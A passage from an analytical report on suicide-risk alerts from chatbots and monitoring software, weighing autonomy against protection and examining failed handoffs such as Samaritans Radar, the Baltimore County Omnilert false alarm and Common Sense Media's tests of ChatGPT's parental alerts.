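In the AFSP poll, 82% of adults said they would be likely to reach out to someone if they had suicidal thoughts, though most of them had probably never had any. *Predictors and patterns of suicidal ideation disclosures among American adults* (Rodriguez, Bandel and colleagues, 2024) found that 75.6% of 1,074 adults who had experienced suicidal thoughts had told someone at some point. In *Characteristics Associated with Non-Disclosure of Suicidal Ideation in Adults*, the share was 52%. The studies surveyed different people and asked different questions, but healthy people imagining a crisis probably underestimate how much shame and fear of being a burden would hold them back.

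People can also misjudge an intervention they have already had. In Knorr and Ammerman's study, about 68% of people who had received a call thought the calls reduced their suicidal thoughts at least a little. But in the phone ratings, when someone's suicidal thoughts had been stronger than usual, the next rating was only 0.27 points lower after a call than without one, on a scale from 4 to 20. The ratings were hours apart, so they could have missed a brief improvement. People who were grateful for the attention may also have remembered the calls as more effective than they were.

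Recipients' promises are no more reliable, given the gap between what people intend and what they do after gatekeeper training. Companies could learn more from what users do, such as whether they enrol when the chatbot suggests it and whether they remove their contact after a warning. But someone who removes a contact in a crisis may be glad a month later that the friend called anyway, or may still be angry.

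### Autonomy and protection

Some of the reasons for leaving the decision to the person at risk are practical. They know which relatives would help and which would make things worse, and they may lose a job or a friendship if the news spreads. Most people with suicidal thoughts also never act on them. Marshall and colleagues cite international estimates that 9.2% of people have such thoughts at some time in their lives and 2.7% attempt suicide. For 16% of participants in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, AI was the only mental health support they used, and if alerts drove them away, they could lose the one place where they spoke openly.

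The case for protection is that death is permanent, while a damaged friendship can often recover. One student in the review by Marshall and colleagues told a suicidal friend's family how serious the situation was. The friend was "very angry" and felt betrayed, but the student thought telling the family was necessary to prevent harm. People may also refuse help because of the crisis itself. Someone who refuses because they believe everyone would be better off without them may think differently once that belief has passed. Families have a stake too. NPR reported that Sophie Rottenberg's parents learned only months after her death what she had been telling ChatGPT.

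The protection argument is strongest when the danger is immediate. Without that limit, a company could use it to justify overriding any refusal of help by blaming the refusal on the crisis. For adults, choosing a contact in advance avoids much of the conflict, because they decide while calm who should know. Users could also choose at enrolment whether removing the contact takes effect at once or after a day. Some would want the delay in case they removed the contact during a crisis, while others would enrol only if they could leave at any time.

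Teenagers are different because their parents are responsible for them and usually have to arrange their care. Alerting a parent to serious danger is a reasonable default, even if the teenager objects. For less urgent concerns, the specialists' caution seems wiser than the parents' wish to know everything, because frequent alerts could lead a teenager to stop talking. Reviewers should be able to send the alert to another adult or a child-protection service if the home is unsafe, for example if the teenager has told the chatbot that a parent is violent.

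## Cases in which the handoff failed

Regulators, journalists and child-safety groups have documented a few failed handoffs in enough detail to identify the step that failed. These cases show how a handoff can fail, but not how often it does. Most alerts leave no public record, and a parent is unlikely to contact a reporter about an alert that led to a good talk with their child.

### Samaritans Radar

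In 2014 Samaritans, a British charity best known for its helpline, released Samaritans Radar, a free web app that scanned the Twitter posts of everyone a subscriber followed. The people being scanned had no say in this. When a post contained a phrase from the app's list, the app emailed the subscriber a link to it. Samaritans (2014) presented this as a second chance to see worrying posts that friends might have missed. The email asked whether the subscriber was worried, and those who said yes went to a page of advice on offering support.

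Samaritans launched Radar on 29 October, suspended it nine days later and closed it permanently the following March. In a later account, the charity acknowledges that nobody had told the people being monitored or asked for their consent. Critics also feared that people would censor their own posts, which would make Twitter less useful to those who found support there. Bullies could sign up as easily as friends could, and ITPro's *The Samaritans defend Twitter-monitoring app in face of privacy backlash* reported fears that trolls would use the alerts to find vulnerable people to attack.

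In a letter of December 2014, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, concluded that Radar had risked causing distress and was "unlikely to be compliant" with data protection law. It reasoned that an email from a respected suicide-prevention charity carries more weight than the original post, and that some of the people flagged were not in distress. The ICO disagreed with Samaritans, which had argued that privacy was not an issue because the posts were public. *ICO* (2015), a post on the blog Information Rights and Wrongs, reproduces the letter in full.

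The letter cites press reports that only 4% of the alerts were genuine, which would mean 24 needless emails for every useful one. Radar could do harm even when the subscriber did nothing, because an alert could lead an employer or a former partner to believe that someone was distressed. The person flagged could not correct a mistaken alert without knowing about it.

Samaritans had spent a year developing Radar and had tested it on many people. But according to the ICO, most of the testers had some connection with the project, and many were keen for it to succeed. They were probably the people least likely to object to being monitored.

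The ICO knew of no complaints showing that Radar had caused anyone damage or distress, but this is weak reassurance. The app ran for little more than a week, and people were unlikely to complain about alerts they didn't know existed. There is therefore little evidence that Radar harmed anyone, and little that it helped. Neither the letter nor the charity's account gives the number of subscribers who contacted the person they had been alerted about.

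Radar's handoff failed because of who received the alerts. They went to people who had subscribed to them, without the consent of the people at risk. When the charity closed the app, it accepted that Radar was "not the right online tool", according to Civil Society, a magazine for charities. ChatGPT's Trusted Contact avoids this problem because users choose the contact. School software that pupils do not know about has part of the same problem, although its alerts at least go to staff with a duty of care.

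### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

At Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, police handcuffed a pupil even though human reviewers had identified the alert as a false alarm within two minutes. The alert was about a gun, not suicide, but the same failure could happen with any alert that several people receive.

Baltimore County Public Schools uses Omnilert, software that searches images from thousands of security cameras for weapons. On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen was outside one of its schools with friends after football practice, eating a packet of crisps. The timeline comes from a joint statement by the school system and the police (Baltimore County Public Schools, 2025).

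| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues an alert |
| 7:05 to 7:06 p.m. | Three officials review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first police officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Allen told The Banner, a local news outlet, that officers pointed guns at him, handcuffed him, bent him over the hood of a police car and searched him. They found only the empty packet. CNN reported that he told a television station he had wondered whether he was about to die.

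The three officials who cancelled the alert were the school system's executive director of school safety, its safety manager, and a school-safety facilitator with the county police. So when the first officer arrived, at least one person working with the police had known for 17 minutes that there was no threat. The joint statement does not say whether the school's police officer or the precinct knew.

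School officials first said the principal had reported the alert without knowing the security office had cleared it. In November, Maryland's inspector general for education gave a fuller explanation, which The Banner reported. The system had sent the cancellation as a text message, but the principal overlooked it. The principal had followed a link in the alert, paused the video and enlarged the image. The inspector general's office found that someone doing this on a phone could easily miss the second message. The principal noticed it only after trying to reach safety staff and hearing from the police that they had cleared the school grounds.

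Under the school system's rules, the principal was not supposed to decide anything. The trained reviewers validate or cancel an alert, and only they are meant to call the police. Administrators receive these notifications "for awareness purposes", according to the statement printed in full in East County Times' *BCPS Omnilert Mistakens Kenwood Student’s Bag of Chips for Gun*. But a principal who sees what may be a gun on school grounds will find it hard to treat the picture as background information. The alert went to 15 people, five in the school system and ten in the police department, and each of them could have set off a response.

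At Kenwood, it took only one person acting on old information to bring the police, and having many recipients made that more likely. If each of 15 recipients independently had a 5% chance (an invented figure) of missing a cancellation, the chance that at least one would miss it would be about 54%. Bystander research suggests the opposite danger, that with so many recipients each would feel less responsible and perhaps nobody would act.

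This could happen because Omnilert's alert went to the principal and the reviewers at the same time, so the reviewers could only try to retract it. Alerting both at once may be sensible when seconds count, but most suicide alerts can wait a few minutes for review. OpenAI's staff review a conversation before the company alerts a trusted contact, so if they dismiss the risk, no alert is sent.

People also dropped the uncertainty as they passed the message on. Omnilert had produced an image for trained staff to check, but the officers who arrived were responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. WMAR's *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* describes officers doubting the alert afterwards, while the police department defended its response. Similarly, a parent who receives a ChatGPT alert could tell emergency services that their child is suicidal, when OpenAI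 has said only that a conversation may have been about suicide.

The inspector general's office recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts and hold training twice a year. It also wanted staff to use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone would see alerts in the same format. Investigators heard that administrators had received training before the system went live, but there were no attendance records to confirm it. For suicide alerts, the safest way to make a correction would probably be to replace the original message, because a second text can easily go unread. The company could do this by sending alerts as links to a page it can update.

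There had been false alarms in the district before. Staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% had required a call to the police. A month after the search, Allen's grandfather told The Banner that Allen was in therapy and avoided the benches where he had been sitting.

### Tests of ChatGPT's alerts to parents

ChatGPT's alerts to parents have failed less visibly. In several tests by people posing as teenagers, they arrived late or not at all. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, reported in October 2025 that alerts "frequently arrived over 24 hours later". In BrightCanary's *ChatGPT Safety Notifications*, a tester describes trying to trigger an alert for several weeks without receiving one. BrightCanary sells a rival monitoring product and used a single account, so its result deserves less weight.

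OpenAI expanded its protections in August 2026 under the name ChatGPT for Teens. Common Sense Media had already been testing ChatGPT for weeks, and it repeated the tests after the launch. It published the results in *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026).

| Accounts tested in 2026 | Alerts | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| One paid account before the launch, 990 messages over several weeks | 2 | 3 hours and 3 days after the first serious disclosure |
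| One paid account after the launch, 450 messages | 2 | Within an hour of testing on the topic |
| More than a dozen new free accounts, each with one conversation of up to an hour | 0 | |

On the new accounts, testers posed as four teenagers who spoke openly about suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder from the first few messages. Alerts came only on accounts with weeks of such conversations, so Common Sense Media concluded that alerts seem to depend on an account's history, not on how serious a disclosure is. If so, a teenager who has used ChatGPT only for homework could describe a crisis for the first time without a parent being alerted.

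OpenAI gave another explanation, telling Common Sense Media that accounts have to be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. It updated a help page to say so. A spokesperson suggested that most of the testing might have ended before the controls were active, according to *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters report. Common Sense Media replied that some of the accounts had been linked for long enough. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe* (Fowler, 2026), an article by a member of the testing team, also describes failures well after the three hours had passed.

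The tests don't show which explanation is right. The new accounts were free and the ones that produced alerts were paid, so the accounts differed in more than their history. Common Sense Media also has not published how many of the new accounts had been linked for more than three hours. If it was six, a system that alerted parents after 40% of such conversations would still produce no alerts about 5% of the time. It is therefore unlikely that ChatGPT reliably alerts parents to a first disclosure, but the true rate could be well above zero.

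A clearer test would link free and paid accounts a day in advance and fill half of them with ordinary homework questions. Testers would then hold the same conversation on every account and wait several days for an alert.

Even if OpenAI's explanation is correct, the three-hour wait is a weakness. Parents may well link accounts on the evening they become worried, and until the help page changed, they had no reason to think the alerts were not yet working.

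The later tests suggest that alerts have become faster. The two alerts after the launch came within an hour, compared with delays of more than a day in 2025. But two alerts are very few, and the delays are hard to interpret because Common Sense Media measured them from the first serious disclosure, while a later message might have triggered the alert.

Parents would have the same difficulty, because neither alert after the launch gave the time of the conversation. Each named the child and the type of concern, and one said OpenAI had "recently" detected a message. A parent reading this on Tuesday could not tell whether the message was sent on Monday night or the previous weekend. The conversations about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders continued, but OpenAI did not send another alert, so a parent might also have assumed that the worst was over.

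Claims Journal's *OpenAI Launches Parental Controls for ChatGPT After Teen’s Death* (2025) reports that when the feature launched, OpenAI said an alert should tell parents enough to have a conversation while respecting the teenager's privacy. The alerts in the tests probably told parents enough to start a conversation, but not enough to decide whether to leave work at once.

Sending an alert can be worse than sending none. One of the four characters was a 14-year-old girl whose mother had died and whose father was abusive. The linked parent would presumably have been her father, and alerting him could have put a real girl in that situation in more danger. Common Sense Media also counted the missing alerts on this character's accounts as failures.

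When no alert goes out, the teenager depends on the chatbot's reply. Fowler reports that ChatGPT named a hotline in 33% of its replies to messages that psychiatrists had judged to warrant a crisis resource before the new teen settings launched, and in 23% afterwards. Referrals to a specific type of professional fell from 68% to 58%, though ChatGPT more often encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult. OpenAI may have changed the model between the two rounds of testing, so the new settings may not be the cause.

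Faster alerts are possible. When Common Sense Media tested AI mental health apps designed for teenagers, similar disclosures led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. Those apps serve far fewer people than ChatGPT, and calling every parent would be expensive. But a call is much harder to miss than an email, and a parent can ask the caller what to do.

Many teenagers may have no parent who can receive an alert. For about a week, testers used accounts registered to adults and gave many signs of being younger, eventually saying they were 13. ChatGPT never moved these accounts to the teen version, so teenagers who lie about their age when they sign up could remain outside the alert system. Adults also remain outside it if they never find the Trusted Contact setting, which NPR had trouble locating.

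### Types of failure

Some handoffs have worked, such as the school alert in Neosho, Missouri, that got a girl to hospital. To learn how often handoffs fail, researchers would need figures that companies have not published. Torney and Radesky's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* lists several, including how many families have linked accounts, how long alerts take to reach parents and how often the system misses a case.

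The table gives one case for each type of failure, with a change that might have prevented it. The last case did not involve an AI, but a friend responding to an AI alert could easily face the same problem.

| Failure | Case | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No one enrolled | Testers told ChatGPT they were 13, but their accounts stayed in the adult version, where no parent could get an alert | Check users' ages as soon as they say they are under 18 |
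| Late | An alert reached a test parent three days after the first serious disclosure | Phone the parent in urgent cases, and put the time of the conversation in every alert |
| Wrong recipient | Samaritans Radar could email anyone who followed the person on Twitter, including bullies | Let the person at risk choose the recipient |
| Misread | School software flagged a poem that a Connecticut girl had written years earlier | Have reviewers check when the pupil wrote the text |
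| Cancellation not passed on | The principal in Baltimore County overlooked the text message cancelling the alert | Review before alerting, and replace the original message if it is wrong |
| Punitive response | Police in Tennessee arrested a 13-year-old over a joke, and she spent a night in a cell | Have reviewers hold back obvious jokes, because state law leaves schools little choice once they know of a threat |
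| No onward help | A person caring for someone suicidal found a six-month waiting list everywhere | Offer a counsellor who stays in touch until treatment begins |
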